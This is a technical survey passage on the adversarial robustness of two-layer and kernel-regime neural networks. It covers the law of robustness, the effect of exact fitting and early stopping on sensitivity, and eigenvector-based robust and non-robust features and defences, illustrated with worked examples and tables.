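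In *On the (Non-)Robustness of Two-Layer Neural Networks in Different Learning Regimes*, Dohmatob and Bietti (2022) assume infinitely many training examples to remove the effects of limited data. The inputs x are Gaussian, and the target is the quadratic function x·Bx − tr(B), where B is a symmetric matrix with no negative eigenvalues. The width m and input dimension d grow together at a fixed ratio ρ = m/d.

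They measure sensitivity by the mean squared length of the input gradient, divided by the same quantity for the target. A value of 1 means the network is as steep as the target, and a larger value means a less robust network. They divide the test error by the error of always predicting zero. The table gives their results for quadratic activations when B is a multiple of the identity matrix. Here s is 1/‖B‖², where ‖B‖² is the sum of the squared entries of B.

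| Network | Test error | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Random start | 1 + s | s |
| Random features, only output weights trained | 1/(1 + ρ) | ρ/(1 + ρ) |
| Tangent features, without the starting function | 1 − ρ, or 0 if ρ ≥ 1 | ρ, or 1 if ρ ≥ 1 |
| All hidden weights fully trained | 1 − ρ, or 0 if ρ ≥ 1 | ρ, or 1 if ρ ≥ 1 |

In each of the last three rows, test error and sensitivity add up to 1, which Dohmatob and Bietti describe as a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. Any function x·Ax − tr(A) with symmetric A has mean square 2‖A‖² and mean squared gradient 4‖A‖², so the network's sensitivity relative to the target equals its mean square relative to the target. The error of a least-squares fit is perpendicular to the fit, so by Pythagoras their mean squares add up to the target's. Measured relative to the target, they therefore add up to 1.

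The trade-off is therefore mild. A network that learns more of the target takes on more of the target's slope but never becomes steeper than the target. Full training makes the network steeper than its random start if s is below 1 and flatter if s is above 1.

Dohmatob and Bietti state that when the hidden layer is trained lazily and the starting function is included, the test error does not change but the sensitivity increases by s. A start that is large compared with the target would then cause a lasting loss of robustness. For their experiments with d = 450, the formula gives an extra sensitivity of 1 in one setting and 450 in the other.

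This theorem cannot be right as stated. When m ≥ d, the test error is zero, so the trained network must equal the target and have a sensitivity of exactly 1, not 1 + s. The proof computes the gradient of only the correction that training adds to the starting function. That gradient is larger because the correction has to both produce the target and cancel the starting function. Adding the starting function back removes the extra part. The cancellation is exact because, in the linear approximation, moving every hidden weight vector wⱼ by −wⱼ/2 subtracts the whole starting function. Dohmatob and Bietti report that their experiments match the formula, possibly because they also measured the gradient of the correction alone.

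Their analysis of random features correctly shows how a badly scaled start can do harm. They penalize movement of the output weights with strength λ, as a stand-in for stopping training after a time of about 1/λ. Along a direction in which the features have mean square u, a share λ/(u + λ) of the starting output weights remains after training. On average over random starts, this remainder adds to both test error and sensitivity. Multiplying the starting output weights by ten multiplies the added squared gradient by a hundred. If λ is zero, nothing remains. With unlimited data, then, a large start causes lasting harm only if training stops early or a penalty limits how far the weights move. But part of the starting weights can remain even after complete training when data is limited, as in the linear example.

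### Starting from zero

A network can also start with an output of exactly zero. One method is mirrored initialization, which *On the Impacts of the Random Initialization in the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2024) defines as

f(x) = (f₁(x) − f₂(x))/√2,

where f₁ and f₂ are two networks with the same starting weights. They cancel at first and then move apart during training. The factor 1/√2 keeps the tangent kernel the same as for a single network. Another method is to subtract a frozen copy of the starting network from the output, both during training and afterwards.

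In the lazy limit, both methods remove the bracketed term from the formula and leave only k(x)·M⁻¹y, so the trained network keeps none of the slope of its random start. Shrinking the starting weights would also reduce that slope, but it could push the network out of the lazy regime. Mirroring avoids this because it cancels the starting output without changing the kernel.

The one-step theorem does not apply to a mirrored network, because the gradient starts at zero instead of about √(d/2). Wang and colleagues' bounds on the effect of training imply that, in a very wide mirrored network, the gradient at a given input grows to at most order C₀. If the network outputs ±1 at that input, the first-order adversarial distance is at least of order 1/C₀, which does not automatically decline as d increases.

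However, C₀ must be large enough for the network to fit its labels, and it can grow with the number of examples and the noise in the labels. A zero start does not reduce the slope needed to fit the labels. In the linear example, a zero start increases the adversarial distance almost ninefold with 10 training examples but makes almost no difference with 700.

### Bounds on the steepest slope after training

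The theorem on one-step attacks gives a lower limit on the slope after lazy training. Evangelidis and Krahmer (2026), in *Width Independent Bounds for the Local Lipschitz Constant of Deep Neural Networks*, prove an upper limit on the local Lipschitz constant, the steepest slope within a region of inputs, for deep networks with smooth activations. Their bound holds at finite widths and does not grow with width, either at random initialization or throughout lazy training. They contrast it with earlier bounds for ReLU networks at random initialization, which grew logarithmically with width.

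A network can be easy to attack even if the bound on its slope does not depend on width. If the output is of order 1 and the slope is of order √d, the decision boundary is within about 1/√d of the input. Dirksen and colleagues point out that Evangelidis and Krahmer's bound grows exponentially with depth, whereas their own bound for random ReLU networks grows only as the square root of a logarithm. They have not extended this sharper bound to trained networks.

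Ordinary training can change how a network's Lipschitz constant, its steepest slope, depends on depth. *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (2023) compares ReLU networks with 64 units per hidden layer before and after training on MNIST1D, a small one-dimensional version of the digit task. After training, upper and lower bounds on the constant both rose with each layer beyond the second, but at initialization the lower bound did not follow this trend. The study attributes the difference to feature learning, so results about the random start may not predict even whether depth raises or lowers the constant in networks trained this way.

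## Why exact fitting can make kernel models fragile

A lazily trained network whose output starts at zero becomes the kernel predictor k(x)·M⁻¹y, so all of its slope comes from fitting the labels. Fitting noisy labels exactly makes the function steep. Suppose two training inputs are a distance δ apart and the true function is nearly the same at both, but noise makes one label +1 and the other −1. Any function that matches both labels must have a slope of at least 2/δ somewhere between them.

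In low dimensions, more data brings inputs with different labels closer together. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) proved that every function that fits n noisy labels has a Lipschitz constant of at least order n^(1/d) when the inputs come from a bounded region of d-dimensional space. For 60,000 examples, n^(1/d) is 245 in two dimensions but only 1.01 in the 784 dimensions of MNIST, where random inputs are far apart.

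A smooth fit therefore exists in high dimensions. Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj (2020), in *A law of robustness for two-layers neural networks*, give a simple one for random inputs of length 1. Each training input xᵢ gets its own ReLU unit, 10yᵢ φ(xᵢ·x − 0.9), which equals yᵢ at xᵢ and is zero outside a small cap around it. The caps do not overlap, so the slope never exceeds 10, however many examples there are. The linear function in the earlier example, trained from zero on random labels, has a slope of about √n when n is well below d. A fitted model's slope thus depends on how many parameters it has and on which of the possible fits training selects.

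### The law of robustness

Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj conjectured that any two-layer network of width m that fits n random labels has a Lipschitz constant of at least order √(n/m). Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a more general law for models with p parameters of moderate size. Up to a logarithmic factor,

Lipschitz constant ≥ ε √(nd/p).

The inputs have length about 1, and ε is how far the training error falls below the noise level, meaning the squared error of the true function. A two-layer network has about md parameters, so the general law again gives √(n/m).

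The proof assumes that the data satisfy a condition called isoperimetry, which implies that a function with slope at most L varies by only about L/√d over typical inputs. The chance that one such function, chosen in advance, matches the noise in n labels is then about exp(−ε²nd/L²), ignoring constants. A model with p parameters can represent roughly eᵖ distinct functions, ignoring logarithms, so p must be at least about ε²nd/L² for one of them to match the noise. Solving for L gives the law.

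Fitting the labels takes about n parameters, and at that size the law requires a slope of order √d. A slope of constant order requires at least nd parameters, or 47 million for MNIST. These figures describe how the slope scales, but they are little help in estimating the slope of a particular network. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (Peter, 2026) gives a version with explicit constants, including a factor of 1/512. With these constants and MNIST's n and d, the lower bound on the slope exceeds 1 only for models with fewer than 50 parameters.

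For ReLU networks, the two-layer conjecture is now proved up to a logarithmic factor. Bubeck and Sellke's theorem assumes bounded weights, and the law can fail for three-layer networks without that assumption. Shmalo (2026), in *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights*, showed that two-layer networks with piecewise-linear activations don't need it. At a typical point where one ReLU unit switches on, no other unit switches, so the network's slope jumps by that unit's full strength. If the slope never exceeds L, the jump is at most 2L. A bound on the slope therefore bounds the strength of every unit, and the counting argument applies without a separate bound on the weights. Removing the logarithmic factor and covering smooth activations at general widths remain open problems.

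The law gives only a necessary condition for a smooth fit, so training may miss one even where it exists. Shmalo trained ReLU networks on 192 randomly labeled points in 24 dimensions while penalizing an upper bound on the networks' slope. As the width rose from 24 to 384, √(n/m) fell from 2.8 to 0.7, but the measured slope fell only from 5.5 to 4.8. The optimization did not reach the true minimum, so smoother fits may exist at these widths.

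### Memorization and slope in kernel models

In *Fundamental tradeoffs between memorization and robustness in random features*, Dohmatob (2021) studies two kinds of kernel models: random-features models, which train only the output weights, and tangent-kernel models. He measures robustness by the root mean square length of the input gradient over inputs spread evenly on the unit sphere. The table gives lower bounds on this length, omitting constants and logarithms, for two-layer models whose training error is at most half the noise level.

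| Model | Conditions | Slope at least of order |
|---|---|---|
| Random features or tangent kernel, infinite width | n below d | √n |
| Random features, finite width | m proportional to d | √n |
| Tangent kernel, finite width | m proportional to d and at most of order n | √(n/m) |

In the proof, the model is f(x) = θ·Φ(x), where Φ(x) is the feature vector. To match the noise in n labels, θ must have a length of at least order √n divided by the typical length of Φ(x). Unless the features are nearly redundant, such a long θ makes the output vary widely over the sphere. By the Poincaré inequality, the variance of a function on the unit sphere is at most its mean squared gradient divided by d − 1, so the output's variance gives a lower bound on its slope.

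The lower bound for the finite-width tangent kernel falls as the width grows, while the infinite-width bound stays at √n. The two are consistent because a lower bound can lie far below the true slope. The infinite-width theorem requires the kernel, as a function of x·x′, to have a nonzero slope at x·x′ = 0, which means that the kernel must have a linear part. ReLU networks meet this condition, but networks with absolute-value activations do not.

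Dohmatob also found in experiments that fitting is especially harmful at the width where the number of trainable weights, md, equals the number of examples, n. With d = 50 and m = 40, the slope of the tangent-kernel model peaked sharply at n = 2,000. The kernel matrix is probably close to singular there, so a little label noise produces large coefficients. Penalizing the size of the weights lowered the slope and removed the peak.

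### Random-features models stay fragile at large widths

Once the width of a random-features model exceeds nd, the law of robustness no longer rules out a smooth fit. Bombari, Kiyani and Mondelli (2023), in *Beyond the Universal Law of Robustness*, proved that the trained model is still fragile. They define the sensitivity at a test input z as

S(z) = ‖z‖ ‖∇f(z)‖.

By the first-order formula, the adversarial distance divided by the input's length is |f(z)|/S(z). For example, if the output is 1 and S(z) is 25, a perturbation of about 4 percent of the input's length brings the output to zero. Bombari and colleagues call a model robust if S(z) stays bounded as n and d grow.

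The model starts from zero, so the random initialization contributes nothing. The model's gradient at z is then a matrix A(z) times the vector of labels. For inputs of length √d, the proof finds the size of this matrix in three steps.

1. Each label is the true function plus independent noise with standard deviation σ. The noise adds σ²‖A(z)‖² to the squared gradient on average, where ‖A(z)‖² is the sum of the squared entries. The true function's contribution is independent of the noise and so is very unlikely to cancel it. With high probability, S(z) is at least (σ/2) ‖z‖ ‖A(z)‖.
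2. After subtracting the average features, A(z) is approximately an "interaction matrix" times the inverse of the kernel matrix. The kernel matrix involves only the training inputs. Column i of the interaction matrix is the rate at which the kernel between z and xᵢ changes as z moves.
3. Let μ be the average slope of the activation, φ′(Z), for a standard Gaussian Z. Column i is then close to μ²(m/d) xᵢ, which has length μ²m/√d. Over all n columns, the interaction matrix has size μ²m√(n/d).

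The largest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix is also proportional to m, so the width cancels. For a fixed nonzero μ, the sensitivity is at least of order σ√n when n is below d, and at least of order σd/√n when n is above d. The theorem allows n to grow almost as fast as d^(3/2), and at that limit d/√n equals n^(1/6). Bombari and colleagues therefore state a lower bound of order n^(1/6) for the whole range, but the steps of their proof give a much larger one over most of it. For example, when d = 1,000 and n = 400, √n is 20 and n^(1/6) is 2.7.

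A linear least-squares fit to the same noise has the same sensitivity, √n when n < d and d/√n when n > d, which suggests why width does not help. Here μ is the slope of the best straight-line approximation to the activation. If μ is nonzero, the random features include a linear function of the input, which the trained model uses to fit part of the noise. This function has only d coefficients, regardless of the number of hidden units.

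The theorem requires noisy labels, isoperimetric data, and a width well above both n and d. It also requires a smooth activation, which excludes ReLU but allows smoothed versions of it. Dohmatob's infinite-width result covers ReLU when n is below d.

### Even activations remove the linear part

An activation is even if φ(−z) = φ(z), as with φ(z) = z². Its average slope μ is zero, so the linear part disappears. Bombari and colleagues proved that a tangent-kernel model with such an activation can fit its labels without becoming sensitive. Their network has 2m hidden units, fixed output weights of +1 and −1, and a mirrored start. It has p = 2md trainable weights. When m is at least of order n, its sensitivity is at most of order

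log m × √(nd/p).

This matches the lower bound from the law of robustness, apart from the logarithm. For this model, having enough parameters is both necessary and sufficient. The proof multiplies upper bounds on the interaction matrix, the inverse kernel matrix and the label vector, so it holds for both clean and noisy labels.

Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj also conjectured that some two-layer network attains √(n/m) at every width between about n/d and n. Their conjecture concerns the steepest slope anywhere. Bombari and colleagues say their result confirms it for a slightly different notion of sensitivity, since their bound holds at a typical test input. Shmalo lists the original version as open for widths far below n.

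The result covers a narrow class of problems. The theorem assumes that m is at most of order d, so when m exceeds n, the number of examples is also limited to about d, or roughly 3,000 for CIFAR-10. The model also gives x and −x the same output, so if the pixel values are centred on zero, a photograph and its negative always get the same label.

Low sensitivity also limits how much the output can vary. For test inputs spread evenly over a sphere, the Poincaré inequality limits the standard deviation of the output to about S/√d, where S is the root mean square sensitivity. With S = 1 and d = 1,000, this is 0.03. Such a model reproduces the labels at its training inputs but gives almost the same output everywhere else. If that output is close to zero, a perturbation of about 1/√d of the input's length can still flip its sign. Low sensitivity on such data is therefore no evidence of a useful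 robust classifier. Experiments on real data are more informative because real classes form separate clusters, and the output can differ between clusters.

Bombari and colleagues trained both kinds of model on Gaussian data with d = 1,000 and on pairs of classes from MNIST and CIFAR-10. They used 400, 800 and 1,600 training examples and averaged the results over ten trials. The table shows their results on the Gaussian data as the number of parameters grew.

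| Model | φ(z) = tanh z | φ(z) = z² |
|---|---|---|
| Random features | Sensitivity levels off | Sensitivity keeps falling and is much lower |
| Tangent kernel | Sensitivity levels off | Sensitivity keeps falling, to about a tenth of the tanh level |

The two activations also differed in the same direction on MNIST and CIFAR-10. This supports the explanation based on the linear part, although tanh and z² differ in other ways too. The result also goes beyond the theorem about random features, because the theorem's lower bound is proportional to the noise and the labels in these image sets contain little noise.

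### Early stopping

All these lower bounds assume that training fits the noise. Hou, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks*, studied what happens if training stops earlier. They consider inputs in the d-dimensional unit cube, with d fixed, and labels equal to a true function f* plus noise. They measure an estimate f by its adversarial risk, which is the average over inputs x and training sets of

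the maximum of |f(x′) − f*(x)|² over all x′ within a distance r of x.

Here r is the attacker's budget, and r = 0 gives the ordinary squared error. The smoothness s of f* is roughly the number of derivatives it has. For any method of estimation, the smallest achievable worst-case risk over functions of smoothness s is of order

r^(2 min(1, s)) + n^(−2s/(2s + d)).

The first term comes from the attack. Even a perfect estimate has this error, because f* itself changes when the input moves by r. If s is at least 1, the change is roughly proportional to r, so its square is roughly proportional to r². The second term is the ordinary error from learning with n noisy examples. The table below shows this learning term with constants set to 1. For r = 0.05, the attack term is 0.0025 in every row.

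| Dimension d | Smoothness s | n = 400 | n = 10,000 | n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.018 | 0.0022 | 0.0001 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.038 | 0.0066 | 0.0005 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.18 | 0.072 | 0.019 |
| 784 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

More data helps little once the learning term falls below the attack term, which happens at about 8,000 examples in the first row and 59,000 in the second. In the last row, a million examples hardly reduce the error, so the formula is informative about images only if their labels depend on far fewer than 784 dimensions or vary very smoothly.

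Hou and colleagues proved that a very wide ReLU network reaches this optimal rate with ordinary training, if training stops at time

t* = n^((d + 1)/(2s + d)).

Time here means the step size multiplied by the number of steps, when the steps are very small. Training up to time t fits a share 1 − e^(−λt/n) of the labels' component along a direction in which the kernel matrix has eigenvalue λ. Smooth patterns have large eigenvalues, so training fits them early. Noise affects all directions equally, but rough directions have small eigenvalues, so stopping at t* leaves most of the noise in them unfitted.

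The stopping time does not depend on the attacker's budget r, so the defender does not need to know r to choose it. Up to a constant factor, the time that is best for clean inputs is also best under attack. The stopping time does depend on s, which is usually unknown in practice. The theorem also requires s to exceed d/2, which is 392 for inputs with 784 coordinates.

### What happens if training continues

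Hou and colleagues also proved that if training continues until the network fits every label, the adversarial risk grows at least in proportion to log(n rᵈ), provided that n rᵈ goes to infinity and the noise is Gaussian.

A ball of radius r around the test input contains N training inputs, where N is n rᵈ up to a constant factor. An attacker can move the test input onto the one with the noisiest label, and the network reproduces that noise exactly. The largest of N Gaussian errors with standard deviation σ is about σ√(2 ln N), so the squared error is about 2σ² ln N. This argument applies to any function that fits the labels exactly, whether or not it comes from a kernel.

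With class labels, the error is bounded, but the attack still works. If 10 percent of training labels are wrong and 20 training inputs lie within the attacker's reach, the chance that at least one of them has a wrong label is 88 percent.

A model can be vulnerable in this way and still be accurate on ordinary inputs. Hou and colleagues examined a kernel with an added spike of width n^(−3/d), much narrower than the typical gap of n^(−1/d) between training inputs. The predictor uses narrow spikes to fit all the noise. Its ordinary error goes to zero as n grows, but its adversarial risk diverges because an attacker can find the spikes.

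They also computed the adversarial risk during training on a noisy one-dimensional sine curve, on similar five-dimensional data, and on medical records with ten variables. In all three cases, the risk fell at first and then rose. It rose drastically in one dimension and levelled off at a high value in the other two cases. They take this as confirmation of the theorem, but the rise in five dimensions probably has a different cause. A five-dimensional ball of radius r = 0.05 contains on average only 0.0007 of the 400 training inputs, so an attacker can almost never reach one. The rise is more likely due to ordinary overfitting, which also increases the error on clean inputs.

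The theorem guarantees harm only after t = n^(1 + 6/d), long after the optimal stopping time. For d = 5, s = 3 and n = 400, the optimal time is about 26, while the guarantee begins at about 530,000.

### Why the results on exact fitting differ

Bombari and colleagues found a tangent-kernel model that fits its labels with low sensitivity, but Hou and colleagues proved that exact fitting leads to unbounded risk. The table compares the assumptions behind the two results.

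| | Random features (Bombari and colleagues) | Tangent kernel, even activation (Bombari and colleagues) | Tangent kernel, ReLU (Hou and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dimension | Grows, with n below about d^(3/2) | Grows, with n at most about d for low sensitivity | Fixed while n grows |
| Label noise | Required | Allowed | Gaussian, required |
| Measure | Slope at a typical test input | Slope at a typical test input | Largest error within distance r |
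| After exact fitting | Sensitivity grows with n | Sensitivity stays low if m is well above n | Risk grows at least as log(n rᵈ) |

The main difference is whether a small perturbation can reach a training input. In high dimensions, random inputs are nearly perpendicular, so a test input is about 1.4 times its own length away from each training input. A small perturbation cannot cover that distance, and the slope at the test input may not reflect spikes around the training inputs. In a fixed dimension, adding training data eventually puts training inputs close to every test input, so an attacker can reach the spikes. The same kind of function can therefore have low sensitivity, measured by the slope at test inputs, and unbounded adversarial risk.

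The logarithmic growth also depends on the noise, since it comes from the largest of many Gaussian errors, whereas Bombari and colleagues assume only that the labels are of constant size on average. Hou and colleagues do not settle the case where d and n grow together, so their guarantee for early stopping does not yet cover the high-dimensional setting in which random-features models are fragile.

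## Robust and non-robust features in the eigenvectors of the tangent kernel

An exact fit can be steep because of label noise, but also because some patterns in the data predict the label yet reverse under a tiny perturbation. The eigenvectors of the kernel matrix M roughly separate these fragile patterns from sturdier ones.

### One function per eigenvector

M is symmetric, so it has n perpendicular eigenvectors v₁, ..., vₙ of length 1, with eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ ... ≥ λₙ. Each eigenvector assigns a number to every training example. If we write M⁻¹ in terms of the eigenvectors, the predictor of a lazily trained network that starts from zero becomes a sum:

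f(x) = k(x)·M⁻¹y = Σ fᵢ(x), with fᵢ(x) = (vᵢ·y) (k(x)·vᵢ) / λᵢ.

At a training input xⱼ, k(xⱼ)·vᵢ equals λᵢ times entry j of vᵢ. Dividing by λᵢ leaves just that entry, so fᵢ exactly fits the part of the labels that lies along vᵢ. When λᵢ is small, k(x)·vᵢ is small at the training inputs, and the division multiplies it by the large factor 1/λᵢ.

In *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, Tsilivis and Kempe (2022) call each fᵢ a feature. The input gradient of f is the sum of the features' gradients, so we can trace an attack on f back to individual features.

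### Useful features and robust features

In 2019, Ilyas and colleagues had already proposed that classifiers are vulnerable because they rely on fragile features, which are patterns that predict the label but break under small perturbations. They trained a network on adversarially perturbed images with wrong labels, and it still reached non-trivial accuracy on ordinary test images. The perturbations must therefore have contained patterns that predict the class.

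Cagnetta, Oliveira and colleagues (2023) review a simple model of such patterns in *Kernels, Data & Physics*. The label y is +1 or −1. One coordinate equals y with probability 0.9 and −y otherwise. Each of d further coordinates is 10y/√d plus Gaussian noise of variance 1. With d = 10,000, each of these coordinates is almost useless alone, but their average is 0.1y with an error of only about 0.01, so its sign almost always matches the label. An attacker who shifts every coordinate by −0.2y turns the average into about −0.1y, and its sign is then almost always wrong. The first coordinate still has the correct sign 90 percent of the time, because a shift of 0.2 is too small to change the sign of 1 or −1.

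For two classes, Tsilivis and Kempe define the usefulness of a feature as the share of inputs at which its sign matches the label. A feature counts as useful if this share is higher than always guessing the more common class would give. Its robustness is the share of inputs at which the sign still matches the label after an attacker applies the worst permitted perturbation to each input. A useful feature is called "useful, non-robust" if its robustness is close to zero. This threshold is lenient, because a feature that is right on only 10 percent of attacked inputs would still count as robust.

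Both measures depend only on the sign of fᵢ, so the factor 1/λᵢ does not affect the robustness of a single feature. But when the features are summed, this factor determines how much each contributes to the slope of f.

### An example with three eigenvectors

Let the inputs be (a, b, c) with a = ±1, b = ±0.3 and c = ±0.1, and let the training set contain all eight combinations of signs. The label is the sign that at least two of the three coordinates share. With the linear kernel K(x, x′) = x·x′, the matrix M has three nonzero eigenvalues, one for each coordinate. Training from zero uses only these and gives the least-squares fit

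f = a/2 + b/0.6 + c/0.2.

| Function | Eigenvalue | Slope | Adversarial distance | Accuracy | Accuracy at perturbation size 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a/2 | 8 | 0.5 | 1 | 75% | 75% |
| b/0.6 | 0.72 | 1.7 | 0.3 | 75% | 75% |
| c/0.2 | 0.08 | 5 | 0.1 | 75% | 0% |
| The sum f | | 5.3 | 0.09 or 0.28 | 100% | 25% |

All three features are equally useful, and each outputs ±1/2 at every training input. But c varies so little that its feature must have a slope of 5 to produce that output, and that slope accounts for nearly all the slope of f. For a linear kernel, k(x)·vᵢ has slope √λᵢ. Dividing by λᵢ gives the feature a slope proportional to 1/√λᵢ, so a feature whose eigenvalue is 100 times smaller is ten times steeper.

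Without the fragile feature, the sum a/2 + b/0.6 has the right sign when a and b agree, which is half the time, and is zero when they disagree. If we count zero as wrong, its accuracy is 50 percent, with or without an attack of size 0.2. Adding the fragile feature gives the sum the right sign when a and b disagree, which raises the accuracy without an attack to 100 percent but lowers the accuracy under attack from 50 to 25 percent. Keeping only the robust features is not a reliable fix, because their sum is less accurate under attack than either feature alone.

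### Why training learns the top eigenvectors first

By time t, lazy training has fitted a fraction 1 − e^(−λᵢt) of the labels' component along vᵢ, as in the analysis of early stopping. In the example, the eigenvalue for a is 100 times that for c, so training has almost finished fitting the a feature before it has fitted much of the c feature.

| Time t | Share fitted for a, b and c | Accuracy | Accuracy at perturbation size 0.2 |
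|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 98%, 30%, 4% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 100%, 76%, 15% | 75% | 50% |
| 10 | 100%, 100%, 55% | 100% | 50% |
| No limit | 100%, 100%, 100% | 100% | 25% |

Tsilivis and Kempe use this to explain why networks seem to lose robustness as they gain accuracy during training. On this account, early stopping keeps the robust features and leaves out the later, non-robust ones, which lowers clean accuracy because those later features carry real information about the label. In the results of Hou and colleagues, by contrast, early stopping leaves noise unfitted, which helps on both clean and attacked inputs.

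The ordering helps only if the top eigenvectors correlate with the labels. A pattern that dominates the images but is unrelated to the class has a large eigenvalue but a vᵢ·y near zero, so it contributes almost nothing to f.

### Attacks computed without training a network

The kernel predictor and its input gradient have explicit formulas at every point in training. An attacker who knows the architecture, training data and training procedure can therefore compute a perturbation without the trained weights or a substitute network. For two classes, if each coordinate can change by at most ε, the best first-order perturbation is −yε sign(∇f(x)), with the sign applied to each entry.

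Tsilivis and Kempe tested whether such perturbations fool real networks. They trained two-layer ReLU networks with 1,000 and 10,000 hidden units, keeping the output weights fixed, on all ten MNIST digits and on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images of cars and airplanes. They used squared loss and a small learning rate for 100,000 steps, which kept the networks close to the lazy regime. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, they capped the perturbations at 0.3 per pixel for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10.

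The loss gradients of the networks and the kernel pointed in very similar directions throughout training. Perturbations from the kernel lowered the networks' accuracy about as much as perturbations from the networks themselves, and both eventually drove it to zero. Networks with different random initializations also had nearly the same gradients, all close to the kernel's. In the lazy limit, networks whose output starts at zero all learn the same function, which explains why an adversarial example for one such network fools another.

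Tsilivis and Kempe subtracted each network's starting output before comparing gradients, since the kernel formula leaves it out. This favoured the kernel, because in a network with large random starting weights, part of the gradient comes from those weights, and an attacker cannot work that part out from the data. Tsilivis and Kempe also note that the claim needs testing on more architectures and datasets.

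### Robustness along the spectrum

Tsilivis and Kempe examined the features themselves, using exact infinite-width kernels for fully connected networks of several depths and for small convolutional networks. The data were again MNIST and the car and airplane images. They measured each feature's usefulness on held-out images and its robustness with a one-step attack on that feature alone. One step may miss the worst perturbation, so the robustness figures are upper bounds.

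Among the first 100 features, those with the largest eigenvalues tended to be robust. Many others were useful but lost nearly all their accuracy under attack. The pattern was similar for every architecture and on both datasets, but robustness did not strictly follow the order of the eigenvalues.

Some of the top features have a recognizable meaning. On an image of a car, the gradient of the fourth feature seemed to reflect the dominant colour and that of the fifth to capture horizontal edges. The useful but fragile features looked like random patterns. An eigenvector depends only on the kernel and the training sample, so it need not correspond to a recognizable part of an object, such as a wheel or a wing. Where eigenvalues lie close together, a small change in the sample can also mix their eigenvectors, so the individual features there are unstable.

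Tsilivis and Kempe then tried to build a robust classifier by ranking the features by robustness and keeping only the most robust. In classifying cars and airplanes, this gave some robustness, which peaked at an intermediate number of features. On the ten MNIST digits, they could not get beyond trivial accuracy without losing robustness. They concluded that the robust features of a normally trained model are probably not enough, which led them to measure how adversarial training changes the kernel.

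All of this comes from simple models and small images, partly because derivatives of the kernel are expensive to compute.

### A proof that top features are stable

Singh, Sabanayagam and colleagues gave a theoretical reason for the pattern in *Robust Feature Inference* (2023). When the input moves by δ, fᵢ changes by (vᵢ·y)/λᵢ times the change in k(x)·vᵢ. If the kernel's input gradient is Lipschitz, the change in k(x)·vᵢ has the same upper bound for every i, so fᵢ changes by at most a constant divided by λᵢ.

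The kernel of a ReLU network does not satisfy this condition, because it has a kink where its two inputs coincide, but a bounded gradient is enough for the same conclusion. A more serious restriction is that the result gives only an upper limit on the slope. It shows that features with large eigenvalues are stable, but not that features with small eigenvalues are fragile. In the three-coordinate example, the slope grows as 1/√λᵢ, more slowly than the limit allows. Singh and colleagues checked the ordering numerically on a linear model with 100 inputs and 1,000 examples.

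### Robust Feature Inference as a defence

Singh and colleagues also turned the idea into a defence for networks that are already trained. It works on the last hidden layer, whose values we can write as a vector φ(x). The output for class c is β_c·φ(x), where β_c is a vector of output weights. The method has three steps:

1. Compute the matrix Σ, the average of φ(x)φ(x)ᵀ over the training set, and its eigenvectors uᵢ with eigenvalues λᵢ.
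2. For each class, give every eigenvector the score λᵢ(β_c·uᵢ)² and keep those with the K highest scores. K is usually the number of classes.
3. Project the output weights onto the span of all the eigenvectors kept for any class.

The projection happens once, so the defended network takes no longer to run than the original.

The justification is a lower bound on the average of y_c β_c·Pφ(x̃), where P is a projection and x̃ is the worst input within a distance Δ of x. The theorem assumes that φ has a Lipschitz constant L and that the labels equal the network's outputs plus independent noise of variance at most σ². The bound is

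β_c·ΣPβ_c − LΔ ‖β_c‖ √(σ² + β_c·Σβ_c).

The attack affects the bound only through the subtracted term, which is the same for every projection. The P with the highest bound is therefore the one whose directions best predict the label without an attack. In the three-coordinate example, a, b and c all score exactly 1/4 although their adversarial distances differ by a factor of ten, so the theorem gives no reason to drop c. Any gain in robustness from the method has to depend on how the fragility of directions relates to their informativeness in real networks.

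The measured gains are small. The table shows the accuracy of an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 under PGD attacks, with perturbations capped at 8/255. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training that penalizes changes in the output. Calibration divides a network's outputs by one constant to make its confidence more realistic. "Transferred" attacks use perturbations computed on the undefended network.

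| Training | No defence | Defended, direct attack | Defended, transferred attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 42.2% | 43.3% | 46.0% |
| TRADES | 51.9% | 53.5% | 54.3% |
| PGD, calibrated | 43.0% | 50.1% | 41.4% |
| TRADES, calibrated | 53.7% | 58.2% | 52.9% |

The large gains for calibrated networks appear only because the direct attacks fail. Dividing all outputs by a constant changes neither the decisions nor the choice of eigenvectors, so calibration should not improve the defence. Under transferred attacks, the defended networks are slightly less accurate than the undefended ones, which confirms that the direct attacks missed perturbations that fool the networks. Singh and colleagues interpret the same results as evidence of a reliable improvement.

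Without calibration, the direct attack is stronger, and the gain of one to two points is more believable. Singh and colleagues also report gains against AutoAttack, a standard suite of four attacks, including a rise in accuracy from 59.5 to 60.7 percent for one larger CIFAR-10 network. But an image should count as robust under AutoAttack only if the network classifies it correctly under all four attacks, so the combined accuracy cannot exceed the accuracy against any single attack. The defended network scored 60.2 percent against one of them, so the true gain is at most 0.7 points.

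Kulkarni and Weng (2024), in *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense*, show that a gain of this size can easily vanish. They count an image as robust only if it survives nine attacks, six of them transferred from the undefended network. Under this test, three earlier defences changed the accuracy of three CIFAR-10 networks by −0.4 to +0.5 points. Kulkarni and Weng's own defence, which masks units that matter little for the predicted class, gained 0.9 to 1.8 points. Without its random noise, it still appeared to raise accuracy under AutoAttack from 56.2 to 59.0 percent, but it gained nothing under the nine attacks. They did not test Robust Feature Inference.

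## What changes when networks learn features

A lazily trained network keeps the features its kernel provides and learns only how to combine them. A network that starts with very small weights must instead enlarge and redirect its hidden weights before it can produce sizeable output, so the fitted classifier depends more on the data and the training method.

### How a small start ends lazy training

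The guarantee of lazy training requires the ratio κ to be small, and shrinking the starting weights raises κ. Training may still be lazy when κ is large, but Zhu and colleagues also prove a condition under which the weights must move far from their starting values.

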